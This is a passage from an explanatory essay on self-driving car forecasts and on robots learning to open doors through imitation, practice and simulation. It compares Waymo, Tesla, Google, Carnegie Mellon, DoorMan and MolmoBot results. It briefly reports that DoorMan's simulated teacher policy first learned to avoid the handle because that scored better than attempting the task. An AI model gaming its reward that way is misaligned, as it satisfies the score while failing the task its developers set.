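where H is the human rate, λ is the cars' rate, and the two numbers set the confidence and the chance of detection. If the cars had half as many deaths as people, 1.1 billion miles would be enough. If they had 5% fewer, it would take 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They recommended adding simulation and other kinds of testing, along with pilot services and rules that change as evidence comes in. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars now looks small, since 4,000 cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under four months. But the calculation treats every mile as equivalent, and a billion miles in Phoenix would provide little evidence about driving in snow. As with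 repeated tries on a single door, more miles in one city cannot show how much cities differ. Developers also update their software, so miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

### One city at a time, or everywhere at once

Waymo limited the task class to areas it had prepared, made the cars reliable there, and then added more areas. It enters a new city in stages:

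1. Drivers travel the streets to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals.
2. The software drives, with a trained specialist at the wheel.
3. The specialist leaves the car, and the company tests it without one.
4. The public can book rides, at first within a limited area.

AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company's first German project begins with the same mapping and supervised tests. The cars locate themselves by comparing the map with laser, radar and camera readings, so the software can concentrate on whatever is moving. As with the aircraft landing system that Lighthill and McCarthy argued about, engineers get reliability partly by preparing the environment in advance.

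Tesla took the opposite approach. Its cars rely mainly on cameras, with no lasers or detailed city maps, and its neural networks learn from video that customers' cars record. The software works on most roads from the start, but the owner has to watch it and take over when it goes wrong. Customers pay for the cars that collect the data, so the system is cheap to expand. The hard part is making the software reliable enough to drive without supervision. Waymo needs that reliability in only one area at a time, whereas Tesla's original promise to private owners required it almost everywhere.

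The pace of Waymo's expansion is the best evidence that its software generalises to new places. Waymo began testing around Phoenix in 2016 and opened driverless rides to the public there more than four years later. In Tampa, Florida, it opened them about nine months after announcing the expansion in November 2025. The software had probably learned most of what it needed for Tampa in other cities. Waymo still maps each new city and tests its cars there, so this is not zero-shot generalisation.

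The cars also rely on human help. Brooks describes three groups: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who give a stuck car instructions such as to turn left instead of right, and freelancers who go out to the cars. Waymo pays the freelancers around $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. The remote staff do not steer. The companies do not publish how often these staff step in, but Brooks says the general belief is once every few miles.

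### How far each bet has got

At the end of 2025 Waymo carried passengers in five American cities. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, bringing the total to fourteen (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). Herger counts thirteen metropolitan areas. Unlike Waymo's other cities, Denver gets regular snow. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

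Waymo has had problems as it expanded. In December 2025 it recalled its software after its cars in Austin had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The federal road-safety regulator was already investigating these cases. In May 2026 the company pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams in San Francisco.

Waymo's safety record is nevertheless good. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel. By Waymo's own calculation, they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The calculation uses crash reports that companies must file with the regulator. A joint study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims.

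By Kalra and Paddock's standard, this is plenty of evidence about injuries. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about 1.4 fatalities in 127 million miles at the national rate. The total has probably passed 275 million miles since then, but that distance is enough only if there were no deaths.

Tesla has made much less progress without supervision. It launched a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, a limited area and an employee in the front passenger seat, so it too began with one city. By October it had reported at least seven accidents, but the crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage. Musk forecast 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, then lowered this to doubling the fleet. He also wanted the service to reach six more cities by then, but according to Brooks it had reached none of them. In summer 2026 Brooks wrote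 that every Tesla taxi still had a human driver in it or in a car following behind.

Driverless taxis therefore exist, several years later than promised and only in chosen areas. Nobody sells a car that can drive its owner anywhere without human help, which is what many people thought the forecasts meant.

### Performance and competence

Brooks's general explanation for such forecasts is that people mistake performance for competence, which he argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) and again in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). *Performance* is success at a particular task, and *competence* is the wider ability we assume lies behind it. If a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that the person knows what shape a frisbee is and whether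 people can eat one. We are often wrong to assume the same of a machine that labels the photograph correctly.

A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then allows them to drive on every road in the country, in any weather. That is reasonable because the examiner already knows that people can, for example, recognise a child chasing a ball or a policeman waving them through. A self-driving car that passed the same test would have shown only that it could drive that route that day, which is why Kalra and Paddock's estimates of the test driving needed run to millions of miles.

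The distinction explains why the early drives impressed audiences so much, but it explains the engineers' beliefs less convincingly. Google's team knew how often a person had to take over. They may have understood that their cars were not yet competent and still underestimated how long the remaining work would take.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks also published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, most of them in the form "no earlier than", and he has scored them every year since. He forecast that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025 or fifty of the hundred largest before 2028. They reached ten in 2026. That summer he declared the second forecast safe eighteen months early, because he expected Waymo to have about ten cities by the end of the year and did not think it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo passed ten sooner than he expected.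 His forecast will probably still hold, though by a smaller margin than he thought, because Waymo would have to add 36 cities in the sixteen months after 1 September. That is more than two a month, compared with about one a month earlier in the year.

He was too pessimistic in at least one forecast, that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one. He defends the forecast, arguing that remote workers help the cars and that the cars do not always stop where he asks. The first objection is fair, since companies had promised cars that needed no human help. But in his mid-2026 review he agreed to count services with remote help towards the fifty cities, which makes it harder to exclude San Francisco.

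The form of his forecasts also favours him. "No earlier than 2032" counts as correct if the event happens in 2033, 2090 or never, so it can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. Even so, his record is far better than that of the executives on his list.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* attributes overconfidence in AI to four fallacies. She also quotes a 1984 warning in which McDermott imagined AI funding collapsing within five years "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll".

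The first-step fallacy, from the 1960s, is the belief that narrow skills lie on a continuum with general intelligence. It fits the forecasters who moved straight from a chosen route to every road. The comparison with the monkey in the tree fits driving less well, because Google's project did lead from ten routes to fourteen cities, although its methods changed a great deal along the way. The forecasters misjudged how far the project had to go more than they misjudged its direction.

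Another fallacy is to assume that what people find easy must be easy for machines. Mitchell cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Most decisions at the wheel take less than a second, so by that rule driving should have been nearly solved. But those decisions depend on years of experience of what other people are likely to do. This seems to be Mitchell's most useful point about driving, because it explains why machines beat the world chess champion decades before a car could cross San Francisco without a human driver.

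Mitchell's third fallacy is the wishful mnemonic, a kind of misleading label that McDermott criticised in 1976. Tesla sold its driver-assistance software as "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's vehicle regulator that the software could not drive autonomously. Mitchell describes such naming as an attempt to achieve full self-driving by redefining the term.

The last fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Driving is a weak test of this belief because a car's body does little. The mistake would matter much more for a robot that has to feel a latch give way.

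Neither Brooks's distinction nor Mitchell's fallacies account for financial incentives. Car makers and start-ups were competing for investors and engineers, and a company that gave a late date for self-driving cars risked losing both. Tesla also earned money directly from its forecast. Brooks writes that many buyers paid extra for its software because they expected their cars to earn money as driverless taxis when they were not using them.

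## Doors learned on real robots, 2021–2025

Roboticists hoped that engineers would no longer have to spend two hours retuning a program for each door. Instead, people would demonstrate on a modest number of doors, a neural network would learn to copy them, and the robot would then be able to open new doors. Between 2021 and 2025, several groups tried this, or something close to it, in real buildings. Four of them reported success rates between 67% and 95% on unseen doors, but each meant something different by "unseen".

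### Why copying goes wrong

A network trained by behaviour cloning may copy its demonstrators well and still move the robot's hand to a point a centimetre too far to the left of the handle. The demonstrators were skilled, so no recording shows a hand in that position, and the network has no example of how to correct the error. Its next command is less reliable, the hand drifts further, and the images look less and less like the recordings. This is *compounding error*, a distribution shift caused by the robot's own mistakes.

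Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the network errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrator gets into, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case the robot never recovers, so it also makes mistakes on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over the T steps where the first mistake could come gives T × ε × T. A robot that always got straight back on course would make only about Tε mistakes.

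Recovering from errors makes a large difference for doors because opening one takes many steps. In *Practical Imitation Learning in the Real World via Task Consistency Loss*, Khansari, Ho and colleagues (2022) recorded ten commands a second for up to a minute per door, a maximum of 600 steps. At one error per thousand steps, a robot that recovers at once makes an average of 0.6 mistakes over 600 steps, and one that never recovers makes about 149. Over 300 steps, the figures would be 0.3 and 41.

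A program that chooses the next word or chess move can match an expert's choice exactly, but a robot's commands are continuous quantities, such as speeds and angles, so they are always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. For example, a one-millimetre deviation that grows by 1% per step reaches 2.7 millimetres after 100 steps and 39 centimetres after 600.

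The proof covers policies that give one smoothly varying answer for each situation, and it uses tasks that the researchers constructed to be hard, so it does not establish that opening doors is hard in the same way. But it helps to explain two practices that robot engineers had already adopted. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of commands before it reacts to a new image. In the researchers' simulations, sequences of four or eight commands drifted less than single commands. The other is collecting more varied demonstrations, including some that start with the hand off-centre and show it returning to the correct path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both practices and traces the problem to the start of imitation learning in 1988.

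### Corrections while the policy runs

Ross and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

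After a few rounds, the data include off-centre hand positions and how to recover from them. The expected number of extra mistakes then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can set the robot back if the expert takes over straight afterwards. An off-centre grip on a handle delays the robot by a second or two. Letting go of a pull door with a strong closer means starting again, and a humanoid that falls loses the rest of the task. In that last case u is about as large as T, so the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

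Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, on Super Mario Bros. and on handwriting recognition, where an expert's answers are easy to get. DAgger is harder to use on a physical robot, because people find it difficult to say how they would have moved a joystick they were not holding. A common compromise is for a person to watch the robot, take over when it goes wrong, and add the takeover to the training data. Somebody then has to stand beside the robot for every correction. None of the four door teams described collecting corrections like this, though a team at Carnegie Mellon University had its robot learn from its own attempts.

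### Google's meeting rooms

Khansari and colleagues, at Google and its sister company X, trained a single network to drive a wheeled robot up to a latched door, turn the handle, push the door open and enter the room. They reported that nobody had done this before without a separate program for finding the handle. People steered the robot through 2,068 demonstrations (about 13.5 hours) at the doors of six meeting rooms, and recorded about 500 more in simulated copies of the rooms.

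They trained the network to give the same commands for a simulated image and for a copy that another network had altered to look real. This made the simulator more useful for choosing which of some 300 saved versions of the policy to test in the real world. A real test took almost a full day, compared with about ten minutes in simulation.

They then tested the best versions on sixteen doors, the six from training and ten from other meeting rooms, with 30 attempts at each. The robot started about a metre away, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in or it took more than two minutes. The best policy, which used only depth measurements, succeeded in 81% of attempts at the training doors and 67% at the others. A policy that used colour images succeeded in 74% and 56%, and one trained on a plain mixture of real and simulated recordings succeeded in 48% and 21%.

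The researchers gave the 67% success rate a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which treats the 300 attempts as independent, although they came from only ten doors. If true success rates vary between doors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance formula given earlier puts the standard error at about 6.8 points. All sixteen doors were also in one office building. The result is good evidence that the policy could cope with a new room, new furniture and different lighting, but little evidence of how it would cope with new handles or closers.

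### An hour of practice at each door

The Carnegie Mellon robot, which cost about $25,000 to build, learned from far fewer demonstrations and then practised. In *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World*, Xiong, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) used twenty objects of four types from four campus buildings: doors with levers, doors with knobs, hinged objects with fixed handles such as cabinets and refrigerators, and drawers. They recorded ten demonstrations on each of twelve objects and kept the other eight, two of each type, for testing.

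The robot took one picture, then chose where to grip and a short sequence from three prepared movements (unlock, rotate and open), with a direction and size for each. It carried out the whole sequence without looking again. This nearly removes compounding error, because the network makes only one decision per attempt, but the robot cannot correct a bad grip halfway through.

The robot practised on each new object in five rounds of five attempts, which took less than an hour. A person scored each attempt 1 for success, 0 for failure and −1 if the arm strained so hard that a safety limit stopped it. After each round, reinforcement learning adjusted the network, using demonstration data as well to keep it close to the behaviour it had learned by imitation. The robot drove itself back to its starting position after each attempt and closed the door if it had opened it.

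Average success on the eight objects rose from 50% to 95%. The gain was largest on the two lever doors, where success rose from 10% to 90%. On one of them the copied policy had never succeeded, so repeating it would not have helped, but practice raised the success rate to 80%. The researchers also tested CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, in place of the human scorer. CLIP scored each attempt by whether the final picture looked more like an open door or a closed one. On two doors, average success after practice was 80% with CLIP and 90% with a human scorer.

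### Cabinet doors in many homes

Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Utility Models*, wanted to avoid any preparation at the site. They trained a separate policy for each of five household tasks. They collected 1,200 demonstrations for doors, and covered about 40 places for most tasks. They could visit so many because they did not need to bring a robot. A person opened each door with a hand-held gripper, made from an iPhone and about $25 of parts, and the phone recorded the images and the hand's movements.

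The doors were on things like cabinets and microwaves. All had long handles, because the robot, a light household model called Stretch made by Hello Robot, had a two-fingered gripper that could not turn round knobs. Xiong and colleagues had found an earlier Stretch too weak for room doors. With an expert steering, it failed all ten attempts at a lever door and a knob door, while their own robot opened both every time.

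The policy succeeded in 47 of 50 trials (94%) on five unseen doors, with ten trials per door. The robot could make up to ten attempts in each trial. After each attempt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used the camera images to classify the door as open or shut. If the result was "shut", the robot returned to its starting position and tried again. Four doors scored 10 out of 10. The fifth, a kitchen rubbish cupboard door with a hole in it, scored 7, and GPT-4o sometimes misclassified such doors as open.

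Across all five tasks, retrying raised the success rate from 74.4% to 90%. If each attempt had independently had a 74.4% chance of success, all ten attempts would have failed in only about one trial in 800,000, so chance does not explain the 10% of trials that still failed. In about half of these, GPT-4o had accepted a failed attempt as a success. Others could not be fixed by retrying, as when the robot knocked a bottle off the table or got its gripper stuck around two neighbouring handles.

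A team at the University of Illinois then tested the door and drawer policies from Robot Utility Models on objects it had chosen itself. A later version of *Opening Articulated Objects in the Real World* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these policies opened three of nine cabinets and drawers in four new places, while the team's own system, MOSART, opened seven. On cabinets alone, Robot Utility Models opened one of six and MOSART opened four. The learned policies often came very close to the handle without gripping it, or went for the wrong handle when several were in view. Gupta and colleagues point out that many of the original tests used separate pieces of furniture in a laboratory, where there was no neighbouring handle for the robot to reach for by mistake.

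The MOSART team ran this comparison itself, and the sample is small. If the two systems were equally good and the runs independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. The drop from 94% to one cabinet in six is harder to explain by chance. It probably reflects the difference between doors that researchers buy for a test and doors that people already use.

MOSART is a modular system in which one part finds the door and its handle, another plans the movement, and a third corrects the grip by touch. In tests in ten buildings, it opened 19 of 31 unseen cabinets and drawers, or 61%. Seven of the twelve failures were perception errors, such as mistaking keyholes for handles or overlooking cabinets with mesh fronts. Errors about the hinge, which had worried the designers of earlier door programs, mattered less than the team expected. With a firm grip, the robot still opened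 a cabinet to 75 degrees when its estimate of the distance from hinge to handle was ten centimetres too long.

### Feeling for push and pull

The system that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 learned even less from robots. Its movements are hand-written in six stages, from approaching the door to driving through it. A program moves the robot to the next stage, or back one if something fails. The main part trained for this task is a vision network that finds where to grip the handle and which way it probably turns. The team labelled 1,303 photographs of handles by hand to train it.

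The robot learns the rest by touch. It detects resistance from a rise in the electric current in its motors, without dedicated force sensors. If a lever will not turn, the robot tries the other direction. To tell push from pull, it releases the latch, moves back slightly and checks the current. In the team's tests this always gave the right answer, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, was right 65% of the time from a picture. In a separate test on five doors, the full system succeeded in 100% of attempts, compared with 40% for a version that guessed these directions and never corrected itself.

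The robot tried twenty unseen doors in eight campus buildings, five times each, and succeeded in 90% of attempts. The twenty seem to include five cabinets, on which it never failed. On the room doors it succeeded in 87% of attempts, with 92% each on levers and knobs and 76% on crossbars. It failed all five attempts on one door with a C-shaped crossbar, which accounts for half of its ten failures. The team attributed that door's failures to too few kinds of handle among the photographs. Doors with large glass areas also caused failures because the depth camera could not detect the panel.

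### What "unseen" meant

| System | Learned from | Tested on | Practice on the test door | Retries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khansari and colleagues | about 2,600 demonstrations, real and simulated, on 6 room doors | 10 other room doors in the same office building | no | only within the two-minute limit | 67% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 120 demonstrations on 12 objects | 8 other objects on the same campus, half of them doors with levers or knobs | 25 attempts | no | 50% before practice, 95% after |
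| Etukuru and colleagues | 1,200 demonstrations on cabinet-type doors | 5 cabinet-type doors in new places | no | up to 10 attempts | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,303 photographs of handles | about 15 room doors and 5 cabinets in 8 campus buildings | no | yes, after a detected error | 90% |

The scores in the last column are not directly comparable. Google's robot had the lowest score but did the most in each attempt, since one network handled everything from the approach to entering the room. Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the door opened more than 45 degrees, whether or not the robot went through. Retries alone could account for much of the gap. If Google's failures had been random, one retry after each failure would have raised its score from 67% to about 89%.

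The best result on room doors without practice came from the system with the most hand-written parts. MOSART's results suggest that hand-written parts also help with cabinets, at least compared with policies trained on about a thousand demonstrations. Neither comparison tests the effect of a hundred times more data. A modular system is limited to the mechanisms its engineers planned for, although the team found MOSART easy to extend to toaster ovens, and it opened four of five.

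Later work moved much of the practice into simulators. Xue and colleagues' robot, trained this way, opened real doors in 83% of attempts, slightly more than the 80% that expert operators achieved when steering the same robot.

### Does practising on each door count?

Xiong and colleagues regard practice on the spot as part of the solution. They argue that a policy trained in a simulator can handle only the kinds of door included in the simulation, and that a robot will eventually meet another kind. Part of this argument is hard to dispute, because a robot can discover some properties of a door only by touching it. OpenAI's robot hand adapted to each cube within seconds, and the robot of Wang and colleagues tries turning a lever the other way when it resists. There is no obvious point between a few seconds and an hour at which adapting stops being part of a general skill.

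On this view, copying, practising and then opening should be judged together as one procedure. It can be said to succeed 95% of the time on the class of doors it was tested on, as long as the claim mentions the 25 attempts, the scorer and the hour. That class has limits that practice cannot remove. For example, none of the three prepared movements is sideways, so the robot could not learn to open a sliding door however long it practised.

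Etukuru and colleagues want robots to work in a new place without any data from it, as language models do. They mainly object to methods that need people to record demonstrations at every site. The Carnegie Mellon robot doesn't need these demonstrations, but the objection still partly applies because it relies on practice at the site. That is practical only if failing does no harm and nobody else needs the door for an hour. A robot delivering a parcel has to open the door on the first attempt or soon after, so the relevant figure is the success rate before practice, which is 50%, or 10% for lever doors.

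One way to test which description fits better is to see whether practice on one door helps with the next. These experiments did not test this, because the robot began each new object with the same policy learned by imitation. If the robot kept what it learned from each door and its first-attempt success rose steadily, practice would be a way of gathering data about the whole class. If first-attempt success stayed at 50%, the robot would only be solving each instance quickly, though even that could be useful. At an hour per door, one robot working day and night could practise on a thousand doors in about six weeks, whereas an engineer would need about a year to retune a hand-written program for each of them.

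The hour may also get shorter or be spent elsewhere. *Video2DoorTraversal* (2026) builds a simulated copy of a door from a single video and trains a policy on the copy. A policy trained on one such copy succeeded in 85 of 105 attempts on three similar doors, without further training.

The distinction matters less for a household robot, because a home has perhaps a dozen doors and they rarely change. A day or two of practice when the robot arrives would cover them all, provided the owner accepts frequent failures on the first day.

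## Doors learned in simulation, 2019–2026

An hour of practice per door is a long time for a robot that may meet thousands of doors. Practice in a simulator is much faster. OpenAI had already transferred skills from a simulator to a real robot hand, but each of its policies handled a single object. The groups that worked on doors wanted policies that would work on objects not used in training.

### Early simulators

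*DoorGym* (Urakami, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt from Panasonic, described a free simulator that generates doors with fixed pulls, levers or round knobs, with 3,000 designs of each. The team randomised each door's size, weight, hinge side, opening direction, friction, colours and lighting, and trained policies by reinforcement learning. A trial counted as a success if the door opened by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

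One experiment measured how much training on varied doors helps. A policy trained on a single door opened it in 92% of attempts, but opened randomly generated doors in only 50%. A policy trained on randomly generated doors opened new ones in 95% of attempts and the first policy's door in 99%. In this case, at least, training on many doors did not reduce performance on a single door.

The task was much easier than opening a real door, though. The handle was a fixed pull with no latch, the robot was just a floating hook, and the policy received the handle's exact position from the simulator. When a network had to estimate that position from camera images, the success rate on random doors fell from 95% to 48%. The network's error was about 3 cm, which the team found was enough to make a door difficult to open. On round knobs, most combinations of robot and gripper scored at or near zero.

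The team also tested a policy on a real robot arm, at one wooden door with a fixed handle. It succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts and took 16 seconds on average, compared with 70% and 5 seconds in simulation. The door weighed 11.3 kg, about half as much as the lightest door in the training range.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *UniDoorManip*, criticised DoorGym for generating its doors from a few templates. They collected 328 door panels and 204 handles, which combine into about 10,000 doors, and widened the range to include windows and the doors of cars, safes, cupboards and refrigerators. They trained separate policies for gripping the handle, turning it and moving the panel, starting with the last so that the gripping policy could learn which grips made the later steps work.

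In simulation, UniDoorManip's robot pulled open 72% to 99% of doors with new shapes in the four categories it had trained on, and 75% and 89% in two categories it had not. Li and colleagues also photographed a robot arm opening several kinds of real door, but gave no success rate in the main paper. In 2026 the *Video2DoorTraversal* team reran both earlier methods on twenty simulated doors. DoorGym's method succeeded in 12.5% of attempts, while UniDoorManip's opened the door in 74% but got the robot through in only 51%. The team was comparing these methods with its own, so it may not have got the best out of either.

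### How DoorMan learned

DoorMan, a humanoid system by Xue and colleagues at NVIDIA and three universities, appeared in November 2025. It uses a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints in its body and 14 in its hands. A pretrained controller handles walking and balance, and DoorMan's policy runs on top of it, issuing commands 50 times a second.

Training began with a *teacher*, a policy that received information only a simulator can supply, including the door's exact position, the position of each hand relative to the handle, and the contact forces on the hands. The team divided the task into six stages (walk to the door, prepare to grip, grip, open, swing the door, pass through) and wrote a reward formula for each.

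At first the teacher learned to avoid the handle. A robot that has just started to grip handles does it clumsily, so it strains its motors, knocks against the door and may fall, all of which lower its score. Standing near the door without touching it scored better. To fix this, the team had the simulator save a snapshot of its exact state each time a virtual robot entered a new stage, keeping the latest 100. Some new attempts then started from a snapshot instead of from the beginning.

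If one attempt in a thousand reaches a good grip, ten thousand attempts from the beginning give the robot about ten chances to practise opening the door. If a quarter of those attempts start from a saved grip instead, it gets about 2,500. With 100 snapshots, the teacher reached every stage after about 1,700 rounds of training. With 10 it took more than 4,000, and with none it never learned to grip the handle. This method cannot be used in the real world, where nobody can put a robot back into the middle of a swing.

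The team then trained a *student* that gets only colour images from a camera on the robot and readings from the robot's own joints. It learned by DAgger, which needs corrections that are awkward for human experts to give but easy for a simulated teacher, because the teacher can compute the right command at every instant. *ViLoMan* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of DAgger on a related task, in which the same model of robot closes a door. On simulated test cases, a student that only copied the teacher succeeded in 32% of attempts, and one trained with DAgger succeeded in 78%.

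DoorMan's student still levelled off at 50–70%, while the teacher succeeded in 80–90% of attempts. The camera cannot show everything that the teacher knows. The robot's hand, for example, covers the handle while turning it. So the student went on to practise by itself, in groups of attempts. Training strengthens or weakens the actions in attempt i in proportion to

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R))/std(R),

where Rᵢ is the attempt's score and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The score depends mainly on whether the robot got through the door, with small penalties for jerky movement. Suppose that six attempts in ten succeed, scoring 1, and the others score 0. The mean is then 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each success gets a weight of +0.82 and each failure −1.22. If all ten fail, every score equals the mean and the student learns nothing, which is why it needs a starting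 policy that sometimes works.

Because the robot is rewarded only for the result, it can discover methods that the teacher never used. For example, it learned to move in ways that kept the handle in view. Success in simulation rose to 81–86%, about the teacher's level. According to the project's website, the teacher took 6 hours to train on one graphics processor, while the student took 768 processor-hours to copy it and another 768 to practise. Learning from images took about 250 times as much computing as learning from the simulator's hidden information.

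### Which of DoorMan's figures come from real doors

On a physical robot, DoorMan succeeded in 83% of attempts, expert operators in 80%, and novices with less than a day's experience in 60%. Xue and colleagues do not give the number of real attempts. If the policy had succeeded in 25 of 30, for example, its rate would round to 83%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%. Reliably telling 83% from 80% would take about 2,600 attempts by each. The policy probably did about as well as the experts.

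DoorMan was also faster, taking about 15 seconds per door compared with about 23 for novices. The operators wore virtual-reality headsets and often misjudged the handle's spring and the door's weight because they could not feel them. The comparison therefore measures the remote control as much as the operators' skill, but it still matters for imitation learning, because a policy that copies these operators would also copy their mistakes.

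The effect of visual variety is better measured. Xue and colleagues trained with six levels of variety and tested each level with 120 attempts per kind of door, all on unseen doors. They do not say whether these tests were simulated, but the tests almost certainly were, because the success rates with full variety match, to the decimal point, the simulated rates after fine-tuning. The last column combines the three kinds of door.

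| Surfaces in training | Lighting varied? | Push, lever | Pull, lever | Push bar | All 360 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain grey | no | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 12% |
| random solid colours | yes | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% | 68% |
| a tenth of the realistic materials | no | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% | 62% |
| a tenth of the realistic materials | yes | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 78% |
| all the realistic materials | no | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% | 69% |
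| all the realistic materials | yes | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 84% |

Random colours and lighting alone raised success from 12% to 68%, although the resulting doors looked nothing like real ones. With all the materials in use, varying the lighting added 15 points. With varied lighting, using all the materials instead of a tenth of them added only 6 points, about two standard errors. At least for appearance, varying a property that had been fixed helped much more than adding variety to one that already varied.

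DoorMan did not run the same experiment on physical properties, so nobody knows how much it gained from varying weights, springs and hinges. The two papers also simulated quite different doors. DoorGym's weigh 22 to 77 kg and DoorMan's 80 to 120 kg, so the weight ranges do not overlap. Their handle heights, 95 to 105 cm and 85 to 95 cm, meet only at 95 cm. A policy that can move a heavy panel may well manage a light one, but neither paper tested this.

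DoorMan's simulator contains five door types in three categories: push doors and pull doors with turning handles, and push doors with a bar. The reported tests use levers and bars, with no separate result for knobs. The robot starts one metre from the door, roughly facing it, so it does not have to find the door or approach it from the side. A desktop computer runs the robot's policy. The website lists three kinds of failure: getting stuck on the door frame, misjudging distance, and meeting a door in a state the simulator did not model.

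Within these limits the result is impressive. The success rates in simulation and in real buildings were almost equal, although the team had not modelled any of those buildings.

### 79,000 demonstrations and three real doors

*MolmoB0T* (2026), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI that first appeared in March, puts more weight on the amount of data than DoorMan, whose training varied the doors. It argues that transfer from simulation has been held back mainly by a shortage of large and varied simulated datasets. Its own dataset contains 1.7 million demonstrations, about 5,700 hours of robot experience, covering eight combinations of robot and task in some 94,000 simulated environments.

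A planning program with full knowledge of each simulated scene controlled the robots without a human operator, at a cost of one or two cents per demonstration. For a door, it chose a grip, moved the hand along an arc around the hinge and started again if it lost the handle. The researchers added small random errors to the program's commands and gave extra weight to its retries, so that the data included recoveries as well as perfect runs. They then trained a policy called MolmoBot to copy the demonstrations, with no data from real robots.

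In 120 real table-top trials in four rooms at two institutions, MolmoBot picked up the requested object and put it in the right place 79.2% of the time. The best competing system, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real recordings, succeeded in 39.2% of trials. The researchers also trained a copy of an older competing system's network on their simulated data instead of its original real data, and its success rate rose from 9% to 47%. The simulated data therefore account for much of MolmoBot's advantage.

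The door policy was trained on 79,000 demonstrations, about thirty times as many as Google's robot had for its meeting rooms. Unlike DoorMan, it also received an instruction to push or pull and a point marked on the door in the first image. In new simulated houses it opened 77.7% of doors to at least two thirds of their range. A version trained on several tasks at once did so for 70.2%.

The researchers then tried it on three real pull doors, three times each. The robot gripped the handle in four of the nine attempts and opened the door in two.

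| Real door | Handle position | Gripped | Opened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, rare in training | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | hardware fault; robot's base hit something; arm reached its limits |
| 2 | common in training | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | hardware fault in every attempt, twice without preventing success |
| 3 | right, rare in training | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | robot's base hit something; hardware fault; missed grip |

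Two successes in nine attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 60%. If the policy succeeded on real doors at its simulated rate of 77.7%, it would do this badly less than once in a thousand times. But hardware faults occurred in five of the nine attempts, three of which failed. Counting those three as successes gives five out of nine, and a policy with a 77.7% success rate would do that badly about 12% of the time. So the faults could explain the whole gap, but only if the policy would have succeeded in all three attempts with working hardware. The other four failures had no reported fault.

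The researchers suggest that handle position played a part. Doors 1 and 3 had their handles on the right, which is under-represented in the training data. The robot gripped these handles once in six attempts, and door 2's handle all three times. If the door made no difference, the four successful grips would include all three attempts on door 2 only about 5% of the time. That is suggestive, but the three doors differ in many ways besides handle position, and the robot also ran more slowly than in simulation, for safety.

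If the explanation is right, the simulator's physics may have been adequate and the training may just have included too few doors of this kind. A test in the same simulator could easily have hidden the problem. If one simulated door in ten had its handle on the right, and the policy failed on every one, it could still reach 77.7% overall by succeeding on about 86% of the rest. More demonstrations from the same generator would have kept the imbalance. Engineers should be able to correct it easily, because they can choose how many doors of each kind the simulator generates.

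### One door copied from a video

*Video2DoorTraversal*, published in August 2026, took the opposite approach and trained on a copy of a single door. The robot has four legs with wheels and carries an arm. The method has four steps:

1. Someone films the door with a phone. Software estimates its dimensions from the video and builds a simulated door with a working hinge and handle. It then corrects the model until a picture of it matches a frame of the video.
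2. An AI agent fills in the numbers for a sequence of prepared movements, such as gripping, turning the handle and pushing. It runs the sequence in the simulator, works out why it failed and changes the numbers. This took 2.5 rounds on average.
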